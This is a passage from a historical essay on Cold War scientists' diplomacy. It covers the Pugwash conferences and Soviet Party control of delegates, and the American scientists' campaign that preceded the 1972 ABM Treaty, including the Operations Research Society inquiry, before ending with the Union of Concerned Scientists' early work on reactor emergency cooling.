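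The Party tried to fit Pugwash into a wider network. Olšáková's chapter in Kraft and Sachse shows that Soviet officials always called it the "Pugwash movement", because they presented it as part of a single world peace movement. They could not run Pugwash as they ran the World Peace Council, but they could control its members in Eastern Europe, where the national groups belonged to academies that the Party supervised. The Czechoslovak group was among the most active until 1968. After Soviet troops crushed the Prague Spring reforms, its leading member, the microbiologist Ivan Málek, had to retire from academic life, and Poland took over Czechoslovakia's privileged position.

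### What Soviet scientists could still do

Topchiev was a loyal Party member who also passed on Western ideas. At Lac Beauport, Leo Szilard proposed private talks among ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev in June 1958, with the support of the scientific head and the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear programme. They wrote that the world, "like the atom", had split in two, and asked for easier movement of scientists and ideas across borders. The Central Committee agreed within days. The talks took place after the Moscow conference of 1960 and became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group.

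In 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper arguing that each side could keep the peace by threatening the other's cities. This contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev forwarded the paper to the Central Committee, which put a forbidden idea in front of the people who made policy. He protected himself by accusing Szilard of wanting a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He also advised against printing the paper, because the Soviet press would have to attack it and so offend a useful contact.

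Evangelista reports in a commentary in Kraft and Sachse that the Soviet Foreign Ministry at first much preferred openly pro-communist organisations to Pugwash. Khrushchev eventually overruled it, persuaded partly by Szilard's letters. The Chinese government, by contrast, stopped its scientists from attending after 1960, and they did not return until 1985. Party support was therefore not guaranteed, and Soviet scientists had good reason to keep showing the Party that the meetings were useful.

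The Soviet delegates' reports are hard to use as evidence. Topchiev told the Academy that the Soviet view had prevailed in the Vienna Declaration, a statement on the responsibilities of scientists that came out of the Kitzbühel meeting. The official statement from the Moscow conference described discussions in a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the Soviet delegation reported internally that there had been arguments with the Americans from the start, and accused the biochemist Paul Doty of provoking them. The accounts differed because the public statement protected Pugwash, while the delegates wanted to assure the Party that they had defended its policies. Historians know much less about what people said over dinner or during walks, when the delegates' directives mattered less.

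Topchiev also exaggerated the influence of Soviet scientists when he spoke to Westerners. At Kitzbühel he read a telegram from Khrushchev, which some participants took as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated government policy. Topchiev replied that it showed how much influence scientists had on the government, but Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing ten days after the conference ended.

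### Senator Dodd and the Johnson administration

Many American scientists were wary of Pugwash. When Eugene Rabinowitch, who led the American group, surveyed scientists about the meetings, 13 of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who replied were opposed. They distrusted Soviet intentions and doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. In Britain, Joseph Rotblat found 48 per cent of scientists in favour, 27 per cent against and 25 per cent indifferent. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told Rabinowitch in 1960 that he was not at all sure the conferences were worth having.

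Western governments also influenced who could attend Pugwash meetings. In 1958 American officials delayed the French scientist Michel Magat's visa until it was too late for him to travel to a radiation conference. He suspected that they objected to his pacifist activities and warned Rabinowitch that holding Pugwash meetings in the United States could exclude people like him. In 1962 NATO countries' travel restrictions kept East German scientists from attending the London conference.

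In 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, published a report on Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences: A Staff Analysis* said that communist scientists arrived as captives of "an inflexible political dogma" and that scientists from the free world had been unable to compete with them. It also attacked Pugwash for its links with Eaton. Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse notes that Dodd relied on favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. The Soviet archives later confirmed his claim that Soviet scientists were under instructions, but not his claim that Western scientists were unable to argue back.

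Dodd's report had little immediate effect. Jerome Wiesner, who had attended the Moscow conference, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and Kennedy sent greetings to the conferences. Wiesner later said that the Soviet contacts he made at Pugwash meetings had been very important to his work for a test ban. Opponents of a test ban treaty revived Dodd's arguments in 1963, when senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow about their country's plans for testing.

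Relations cooled under Lyndon Johnson. He sent greetings to a conference in India early in 1964. But when Doty and Wiesner asked in September for another message, to a conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high". The files show that a State Department official had given Bundy a more practical reason, warning him that a greeting might hurt Johnson in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

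Rubinson doubts that the danger was serious, because he found no comments on Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964. But Johnson once said that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism. He also disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists and preferred to use them on domestic programmes. Dodd's report may therefore have done more harm through Johnson's fear of it than through any public reaction.

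The Karlovy Vary conference made matters worse when one of its working groups unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for NATO allies to share control of nuclear weapons. Llewellyn Thompson, a senior State Department official, called the result "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies" and doubted that the conferences were useful. Bernard Feld, who organised the American group, answered that an occasional Soviet propaganda success was "a small price to pay" for talking to influential scientists from Eastern Europe.

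Even so, Feld tried to address Thompson's complaint at the next conference, in Venice in 1965. He told Rabinowitch that he had taken more of an "establishment" attitude than usual because many people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test. Thompson was still dissatisfied, and warned Feld after the conference that the government would probably lose sympathy for the meetings unless the statements stopped or became more balanced. Johnson then refused to send a greeting to the following conference, in Addis Ababa, although its subject was science in developing countries.

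### Eaton, Russell and the CIA

Eaton's generosity became a problem as his politics became better known. He hosted Khrushchev in 1959 and accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Aleksandr Shveitser, a Soviet translator at many Pugwash conferences, recalled that Soviet leaders did not take Eaton's offers to mediate very seriously but valued the propaganda.

Rabinowitch and two colleagues publicly distanced themselves from Eaton in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1960. When Eaton wanted to attend the conference in India, Rabinowitch feared that Eaton would be disruptive but thought his donations gave him a right to come. Rabinowitch suggested inviting him for the last few days, when he could cause less trouble.

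The American group also decided to stop taking Eaton's money, but it struggled to manage without it. In 1963 it thought it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually raised about half that. Of about thirty foundations it approached that year, at least 22 gave nothing. In 1967 an administrator asked whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables" for fundraising, and then asked Eaton for $10,000.

Russell was easier to avoid because Pugwash did not need his money. In 1960 he formed the Committee of 100, which organised civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, and Rabinowitch thought Pugwash had become too tame for Russell. Later in the decade Russell set up a mock trial of President Johnson over the Vietnam War. The biologist Alexander Rich worried that the publicity would make senators and other influential Americans less willing to recommend Pugwash.

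Pugwash also faced accusations of American influence. Early in 1967 the *New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly funded student, academic and cultural groups through private foundations. Linus Pauling claimed, without evidence, that Pugwash had received $100,000 from the agency in 1961. Eaton had already accused a group of "aggressively anti-communist" American participants, some of them with CIA links, of taking over the conferences.

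Feld checked and found that the foundations named as CIA fronts had all turned Pugwash down. He joked that the agency must have judged the group too unreliable or too feeble to be worth paying. Rabinowitch remembered a possible grant of $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, which had passed on CIA money, but thought the grant might have come before the fund started doing that. Nothing in these letters suggests that the agency controlled Pugwash.

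There is better evidence that other Western institutions tried to influence Pugwash. In 1960 the Ford Foundation told the American group that it would have to replace its leaders with more "reliable" people, such as Doty, to get a grant. The group refused and got the money anyway. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans intended to plant official views at a conference in Dubrovnik.

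Rubinson finds that the American leaders took the CIA rumours more seriously than the charge of communist influence. Looking pro-Soviet weakened their access to Washington, but if they had looked like agents of the US government, their European and Soviet colleagues might have stopped trusting them, and the conferences could not have continued without that trust.

### Were the Western scientists dupes?

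Some Pugwash statements matched Soviet policy. The statement from the first conference included points on disarmament and testing that suited the Soviet government. The Karlovy Vary working group opposed a NATO plan that the Soviet government also opposed. A later conference in Nice called for the complete withdrawal of American forces from Vietnam.

But the Western participants could have reached these positions without Soviet help. Many Americans opposed the Vietnam War. The geneticist Bentley Glass, another leader of the American group, denied that the Soviets had distorted American opinion on the multilateral force and said that the State Department overestimated American support for it. Frank Long of Cornell University conceded that the Karlovy Vary statement was "rather hard on the American position" but did not think it mattered much.

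The Western scientists disagreed with Moscow on other questions. Szilard defended nuclear deterrence when the Soviet Union was demanding complete disarmament, and the Americans argued with their hosts at the Moscow conference. In 1968 Doty presented a paper that advised, "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia." The Soviet participants eventually came closer to the American scientists' view on missile defence.

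The scientists also understood Soviet aims. Alvin Weinberg, an American physicist, recalled a conference where the Soviet delegates "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller warned the American leaders that Pugwash would lose its value if people came to see it as a communist front. He proposed confining speeches against American policy to one full session so that the smaller working groups could get on with their discussions. That year Foy Kohler of the State Department noted that American participants regarded one critical statement as "bacon" for the Soviet delegates to take home. The Americans knowingly accepted such statements in return for access, though this could still be a bad bargain.

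Pugwash's procedures made that bargain more favourable to Moscow. Soviet scientists, unlike Western ones, could not safely criticise their own government, so statements that needed everyone's agreement could include criticism of the United States but usually not of the Soviet Union. Such statements could look like Soviet manipulation even when every Western participant had said what he believed.

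The same imbalance made it difficult for Pugwash to defend a Soviet scientist against his own government. In January 1980, the Soviet leadership exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. The Soviet Pugwash group belonged to an academy that answered to that leadership, so a joint protest would have required the group's members to condemn the people who decided whether they could travel.

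### Seismologists in Kazakhstan

The strongest case for contacts between Soviet and American scientists comes from 1986. That May the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed that American seismologists could set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The physicist Evgenii Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy and an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, championed the project in Moscow. The Americans began recording in July.

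In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree on even a handful of inspections a year, but now American scientists were working near one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union. The project resembled the black-box system that Pugwash scientists had proposed in 1962, except that foreign staff came with the instruments.

The Soviet government had its own reasons to agree. It had suspended its tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so it gained by showing that verification was possible. It also had no explosions to hide when the seismologists arrived. Velikhov and his American partners removed one objection to a complete test ban, but the Reagan administration continued testing and no ban followed at the time. Pugwash was not a party to the agreement, which scientists arranged through other contacts, so the agreement is better evidence that unofficial contact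 between scientists could work than that Pugwash was effective.

### The claims about Gorbachev

Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, cite praise from Gorbachev and Henry Kissinger as a sign that Pugwash's work mattered politically. They also note that Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* credits Pugwash with helping to prepare the 1972 limits on missile defence and the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Praise from retired statesmen is weak evidence, since they lose nothing by giving it and rarely name a decision that Pugwash changed.

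Anatolii Cherniaev, Gorbachev's main foreign policy aide, mentioned the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in his first published article, an obituary of Joliot-Curie. Evangelista says that Cherniaev's appreciation of Pugwash led him to support it and related projects under Gorbachev. But Cherniaev had also worked on an international communist journal in Prague in the early 1960s, where he and other future reformers met foreign communists with less orthodox views. Evangelista himself considers any single explanation for the end of the Cold War unsatisfying.

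Some participants claimed less for Pugwash. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote in 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", although he thought they had educated people, some of them very important. Feld said in 1981 that Pugwash had become less interesting during the détente of the 1970s because the two governments had many other ways to talk. By this reasoning, Pugwash was most useful when official relations were worst, as they were in its first years.

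### Pugwash after the Cold War

Pugwash registered with the United Nations as an international non-governmental organisation in 1991. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat for efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics and eventually eliminate them. Evangelista notes that Pugwash was still being called a communist front at the time of the ceremony, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

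Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the difficulty Feld had faced at Venice. If an organisation condemns a government, it may lose the participants whom that government allows to travel, but if it stays silent, it may lose its credibility with everyone else.

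## The debate that led to the 1972 limits on missile defence

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each agreed not to defend its whole territory against the other's nuclear missiles. An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and destroys them with interceptors, which in the 1960s also carried nuclear warheads. American scientists had argued against these systems for more than a decade, at first inside the government and later in public. Some of them made the same arguments to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash conferences, and Pugwash probably has a stronger claim to credit for the treaty than for any other agreement.

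### How an attacker could defeat the interceptors

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published the best-known technical case against ABM systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that an attacker could confuse the defence with decoys, blind its radar or exhaust its interceptors.

Decoys work because there is no air in space to slow light objects down. A metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can look the same on radar. Time's *The ABM* also mentions dummy warheads and chaff (masses of tiny metal strips). The atmosphere slows the lighter decoys, which reveals the real warheads, but by then only fast, short-range interceptors can reach them. Each battery of these interceptors protects a small area, so a country would need a great many batteries to defend all its cities.

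An attacker can blind radar by exploding a warhead high above the defended area. The explosion strips electrons from the surrounding air, and these electrons absorb and bend radar waves, hiding the warheads that follow. The defender's own nuclear interceptors have the same effect. In 1966, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which favoured an ABM system, put this problem, known as blackout, first in its list of technical problems.

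The Soviet Union built 64 interceptors around Moscow. If the United States refitted single-warhead missiles to carry three warheads, each refitted missile would add two. The table shows how many extra warheads the United States would need to exhaust the interceptors and still land as many on Moscow as it could have with no defence there.

| Interceptors fired at each object | Decoys with each warhead | Extra warheads needed | Missiles to refit |
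|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | None | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

In the last row the defender can fire at 32 objects, but on average only one in four is a warhead. The table favours the defence by assuming that every object fired at is destroyed and that the radar keeps working. The actual American response far exceeded these numbers. According to von Hippel, the United States developed multiple-warhead missiles and added thousands of warheads to overwhelm the Moscow system.

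American officials hoped a light defence would at least work against China, which had no intercontinental missiles yet and presumably could not fit decoys to its first ones. Bethe replied that the Chinese would know in general how the American defence worked, and that their own deployment would "probably be determined by our ABM system".

### Two arguments about stability

The opponents also argued that an ABM system could be dangerous even if it worked fairly well, partly because it would speed up the arms race. If a country can overcome its rival's defence by adding warheads, and warheads cost less than interceptors, it will add them. Both countries then have larger arsenals and neither is safer. This argument depends on the relative cost of attack and defence, and not every expert accepted the opponents' estimate. The Defense Science Board task force thought that money spent on an ABM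 system might buy "substantially more deterrence" than a major upgrade of offensive missiles.

The other danger was that defences might tempt a country to strike first in a crisis. If two countries each had 1,000 missiles and a defence that could stop 200, the defence would do little against a full attack, because 800 missiles would get through. But if one country struck first and destroyed 850 of the other's missiles on the ground, its defence could stop all 150 that remained. Each government would therefore have a reason to fire first, and would know that the other had the same reason.

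Neither argument applies well to a defence that protects only missile silos. Such a defence leaves cities exposed and makes it more likely that a country can retaliate after an attack, which should discourage a first strike. President Nixon took advantage of this in 1969.

### Johnson overrules his advisers

For ten years the scientists won the argument against missile defence in private. *Advice and Dissent* describes how the army proposed in November 1957, soon after Sputnik, to turn its anti-aircraft missiles into an ABM system within three years for $6.7 billion. Eisenhower consulted PSAC and refused. Kennedy attacked that refusal during the 1960 campaign, but once he was in office his science advisers persuaded him to refuse as well.

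By January 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and much of Congress were pressing President Johnson to build a missile defence system. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, opposed it and brought every past and current presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to the White House. According to Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, they all said that a nationwide defence against a Soviet attack would not work and that the country should not deploy one, though a minority favoured a thin defence against China.

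On 14 September 1967 Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence an election issue. Four days later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin system aimed at China. In the same speech he warned of the "mad momentum" of nuclear weapons programmes and named seven scientists who had unanimously advised against a defence aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that six of the seven had also opposed a defence aimed at China. Primack and von Hippel conclude in *Advice and Dissent* that Sentinel was really a response to the Republicans.

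### Suburban protests and Senate hearings

Congress approved the first money for Sentinel without much debate. Opposition grew only when the army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. Some of the interceptors were to carry warheads of up to five megatons, and people in the suburbs did not want them nearby. Many scientists who had opposed the system from inside the government had since left office, and they joined these residents in lobbying Congress. Von Hippel believes Congress began listening to the scientists only after the public became involved.

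The army tried to recruit scientists to defend Sentinel. In a letter that the *Washington Post* obtained, Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor complained that Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner had criticised the system in print. He wanted scientists outside the government to answer them, and promised "all possible assistance" to any who wrote articles supporting it. The letter appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), which takes the opponents' side.

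In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no witnesses against the administration's proposals. In March 1969 a Foreign Relations subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee invited several critics, including Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director. They raised both technical and strategic objections. As the debate went on, opponents relied more on the technical ones, which they hoped would persuade senators who did not care for arms control.

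President Nixon announced a revised system, Safeguard, on 14 March. He conceded that no available defence could protect American cities from a full Soviet attack, and that trying to build one might look like preparation for a first strike. Safeguard used essentially the same equipment as Sentinel but moved it away from the cities, mainly to protect Minuteman missile silos.

Moving the planned defences from cities to missile silos answered the suburban protesters and weakened the argument that missile defence was destabilising, so the scientists concentrated on whether Safeguard could protect the silos. Its designers had planned the equipment to defend cities, so it depended on a few large, expensive radars. An attacker could disable the interceptors by destroying those radars.

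When Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird testified, Senator William Fulbright challenged him to name independent scientists who supported the Safeguard system. Laird supplied eight names, and Gore invited four of them. Detlev Bronk, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Gordon MacDonald testified in favour, but none tried to rebut the technical objections. Teller and Wigner saw Safeguard as a step towards the defence of cities that Nixon had just rejected.

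The administration also overstated its scientific support. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that he had discussed Safeguard with PSAC before the decision. Garwin, a PSAC member, later wrote that Foster had first brought it to the committee on 17 March, three days after Nixon's announcement. Foster also cited a report by an outside panel, but the physicist Sidney Drell, who served on the panel, objected that it had not made the recommendations Foster implied.

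In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop the Safeguard missile defence system. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, making the result 51 to 50. The following year Senator John Stennis, a supporter of Safeguard, led the Senate in removing the part meant to defend the whole country against China.

The vote would probably not have been so close without the protests, since Congress had paid little attention in 1968, when most of the scientists' objections were already available. But Nixon had moved the sites away from the suburbs five months before the vote, and half the Senate still opposed him. Discontent over the Vietnam War explains some of that opposition. The scientists' testimony best explains why senators focused on the radars and the number of interceptors, which were unrelated to the protesters' fears.

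### The Operations Research Society inquiry

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned nuclear strategist, was Safeguard's most active defender outside the administration. On 8 November 1969 he asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research, which grew out of the study of military operations during the Second World War, uses mathematics to analyse practical decisions. The society had about 8,000 members, and *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* says that setting professional standards was one of the society's original aims. Wohlstetter was a member, but the scientists he complained about were not, and they refused to take part.

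The society published its findings in September 1971. A six-man committee had written ten pages of guidelines for analysts and a much longer appendix that criticised six ABM opponents by name. The six included Wiesner, the physicists Steven Weinberg and Wolfgang Panofsky, and George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) quotes the report as calling testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error".

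The committee spent twelve pages on a disagreement between Wohlstetter and Rathjens about what share of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack if undefended. Wohlstetter calculated 5 per cent and Rathjens 25 per cent. The administration had suggested that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union might have 420 large SS-9 missiles with three warheads each, or 1,260 in total.

A simplified calculation shows how experts could get such different answers. Suppose a fifth of the Soviet warheads fail and each working one has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the attacker can detect every failure and immediately send a replacement, which analysts called reprogramming, about one working warhead reaches each silo and about 50 Minutemen, or 5 per cent, survive. If the attacker must assign all its warheads in advance, 260 silos get two warheads and 740 get one, and about 19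 per cent of the missiles survive. Without reprogramming, lowering the chance of destroying a silo from 95 to 87 per cent raises the share that survive to 25 per cent.

The committee did find mistakes. Rathjens had said that his opponents assumed an attacker could replace every failed missile, but Wohlstetter had apparently assumed that 15 per cent of failures could not be replaced, and Rathjens admitted the error. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long account of the debate, thought Rathjens had at first exaggerated how safe Minuteman was. But Margolis pointed out that Rathjens had publicly backed away from that position two months before the Senate vote, a change the committee did not mention.

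Critics of the inquiry objected above all that it hardly considered whether Safeguard would protect the missiles. Safeguard's opponents had conceded that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable, but they argued that Safeguard would not help then, because it was useful against only a narrow range of Soviet forces. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a smaller force without any defence, and a larger force would overwhelm the interceptors. Garwin thought the Soviet Union would have trouble building a force within that range even if it tried.

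Doty also accused the committee of using a double standard. It let Wohlstetter assume that the Soviet Union could reprogram its missiles, and spent nine pages suggesting how this might work, although he had offered no evidence that the Soviets had the technology. But when Panofsky doubted that Soviet submarines could keep Minuteman in its silos by exploding warheads overhead, the committee said he should have shown that every reasonable version of the tactic would fail. Doty himself opposed ABM systems, but the comparison is easy to check and supports him.

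The procedure was also poor. The society's officers and council voted eight to five to release the report, and two of the eight had helped draft it. Howard Berger, a committee member, had been a Pentagon official responsible for strategic systems during the debate, and Rathjens had once removed him from a senior position at a research institute. Panofsky learned of the investigation only when someone sent him the finished report.

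The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, defended the right to judge outsiders in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters in its journal. He wrote that statisticians could properly criticise Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour whether or not Kinsey claimed to be a statistician. The journal's editor added that Rathjens had listed "operations analysis" among his specialties in a directory of scientists, which undermines Doty's claim that none of the six considered himself part of the field. Edie's comparison justifies criticising the calculations, but not a verdict on professional conduct from a committee that included an interested party.

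Philip Morse, the society's first president, threatened to leave it. But Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, congratulated the society and predicted that experts who testified to Congress would be "considerably more careful" in future. Almost everyone Doty knew who understood the technical questions judged the report by their view of ABM systems. But he also met people with experience in other areas of policy who read it carefully and thought it made a strong case against the scientists.

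That last reaction matters most for experts who testify as advocates. Errors in a secondary calculation damaged the opponents' credibility with readers who could not judge the main question, on which the opponents were largely right. In 1970 Laird told Congress that the Soviet threat might grow "considerably larger" than Safeguard could handle, and the Pentagon began developing the smaller radars that the opponents had recommended. The opponents used official statements to argue that the threat to Minuteman was receding in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972).

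Primack and von Hippel had expected censure by colleagues to keep scientist advocates accurate. The inquiry was an attempt at such censure, but the committee mainly examined the points that one side's leading advocate had chosen. Doty feared that further investigations would make scientists less willing to testify. He proposed that congressional committees hire small, balanced panels of consultants to question witnesses from both sides during the hearings, while there was still time to correct mistakes. Robert Machol, who wrote the introduction to the society's report, viewed the debate itself more favourably, and in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* he called it the first time that the technical arguments for such a decision "were fully explored before the public".

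### How the argument reached Soviet scientists

The Soviet government long rejected limits on missile defence because it saw interceptors as purely defensive. McNamara explained the American objections to Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin dismissed them. American scientists had been making the same case to their Soviet colleagues since the early 1960s.

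Much of this discussion took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, the private talks that Leo Szilard had proposed in 1958. Von Hippel says the group met after Pugwash conferences from 1961 to 1975. Paul Doty led the Americans, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who also headed the Soviet Pugwash delegation, led the Soviets. Some of the Americans had already discussed nuclear strategy at a Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960. Its participants included Doty, Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, according to Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023).

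Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical when Americans argued against ABM systems in January 1964. He became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who knew him before and after credited those meetings with changing his mind, though accounts of his views vary.

Evangelista argues in his book *Unarmed Forces* that such conversations led to the ABM Treaty. In his account, American scientists convinced influential Soviet colleagues that missile defences were destabilising, who then convinced their leaders. Some of these colleagues knew the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin or members of the government's arms control commission. Others could speak to senior figures in the Academy of Sciences, whom the leaders respected.

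The Soviet government also followed the discussions directly. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. A KGB officer among the participants could report to Moscow. The Party's efforts to control its delegates may therefore have helped bring American arguments to its leaders.

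### Did the scientists change the Soviet decision?

The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is strong. The Americans' reasoning was unfamiliar in the Soviet Union, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if they thought an attack was coming. At least two important Soviet participants were sceptical at first, and Millionshchikov changed his mind after repeated meetings with the Americans.

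It is less certain whether they would have changed their minds anyway. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose ABM systems by reading American publications and thinking about the problem themselves, but they seem to have been unusually independent. American articles also focused mainly on American interests, while the scientists could explain in person why limits would benefit the Soviet Union and answer objections over several years.

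The evidence is weaker for the leaders. Historians know that the scientists had opportunities to advise them but have very little record of what the scientists said. Soviet officials did begin to argue, in public and in private talks with the Americans, that missile defences were destabilising. They may have believed it, or adopted the Americans' language to show they were ready to negotiate. They could also have learned the argument from American officials such as McNamara.

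Evangelista supports his case by quoting a report to the Academy that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972, which listed the ABM Treaty among the agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. But Millionshchikov was assessing an organisation in which he had a leading role, and he also credited it with treaties on biological weapons and the seabed. Doty, who was also describing the results of his own work, wrote before the treaty that private discussions had "greatly aided" the change in Soviet opinion from late 1967.

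The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had concluded that missile defence was useless. Their projects had gone badly, and according to some internal assessments the technology was unworkable. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with the United States. If they no longer expected much from ABM systems, they could give them up without losing much, whatever they thought about strategic stability.

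Evangelista believes that considerable optimism about the technology remained in Moscow. If so, the wish for an agreement would probably not have been enough, and the scientists' argument could have been decisive. The two accounts seem about equally likely on the available evidence. Soviet technical assessments from 1967 to 1971 would help show which is correct, as would records of the meetings where leaders decided what to propose. Even if Evangelista is right, the scientists succeeded partly because their leaders already wanted an agreement. He lists the rough equality of the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race among the other causes.

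### The treaty and its end

The American and Soviet governments had hoped to begin negotiations in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. By then the Nixon administration was defending Safeguard partly as something to trade for Soviet concessions. Von Hippel says that Nixon was "forced to cash in" the system to get limits on the Soviet one because Congress was turning against Safeguard.

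Supporters of Safeguard could reply that Nixon would have had nothing to trade if the scientists had won the vote in August 1969. That is reasonable if Soviet leaders feared the American system or still valued their own. But if they already thought missile defence was useless, they needed neither Safeguard nor the scientists' arguments to persuade them to accept limits.

The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a Safeguard site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

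The treaty did not stop the arms race. The Soviet stockpile of warheads continued to grow quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a nationwide defence anyway. The treaty's greater effect was diplomatic, as it made later negotiations easier. The treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles were the first agreements between the two countries to limit their strategic weapons.

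The treaty survived the revival of American missile defence under President Reagan in 1983. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years afterwards, contrary to a simple version of the arms race argument. However, the United States built only a few dozen interceptors against intercontinental missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

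## The Union of Concerned Scientists and federal regulators

The scientists who founded UCS opposed missile defence and the Vietnam War, but the organisation became best known for challenging the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) over nuclear power stations. In 1972 and 1973 it publicly questioned the AEC's experts about whether emergency cooling would work in a reactor accident. The AEC then tightened its limits, though later tests showed that the cooling worked better than UCS had predicted.

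### From a research stoppage to reactor safety

In December 1968 two graduate students showed Kurt Gottfried, a Cornell physicist visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a proclamation calling for a research strike against American foreign and military policy. According to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, Gottfried rewrote it in a form that "might be acceptable to the more senior faculty" and took it to two MIT physicists, Herman Feshbach and Francis Low. Many students and professors signed. On 4 March 1969 they stopped research for the day and held a teach-in.

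The signers wanted to examine government policy wherever science and technology mattered, and to turn research away from weapons and towards environmental and social problems. UCS's scope was therefore much wider than physics, its founders' own field, from the start. Its environmental committee's first major project was a study of how well the Massachusetts health department controlled air pollution, inspected meat and regulated pesticides. The department changed some of its practices as a result.

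UCS turned to reactors in 1971, when it contested the operating licence for the Pilgrim plant near Plymouth, Massachusetts. Henry Kendall, an MIT particle physicist, and Daniel Ford, who had trained as an economist, led the work. Neither was a reactor engineer, so they relied heavily on the AEC's own test results and documents.

### What happens when a reactor loses its coolant

Most American power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the core. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, usually made of a zirconium alloy. Regulators judged emergency cooling by assuming a complete break in the largest pipe carrying water to the core. The high-pressure water would flash into steam and rush out.

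The chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms would go on producing heat. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 just after it shuts down and about 40 an hour later. Without water to remove this heat, the core melts.

Emergency cooling systems must force new water into the core quickly, because the cladding, the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel, deteriorates as it heats up. Gas inside the tubes makes them swell, which narrows the channels between them. Hot zirconium also reacts with steam, which gives off more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the metal brittle. When cold water arrives, brittle tubes can shatter and drop their fuel into a heap that water cannot cool properly. The system must therefore keep the cladding reasonably tough, which is harder than keeping it from melting.

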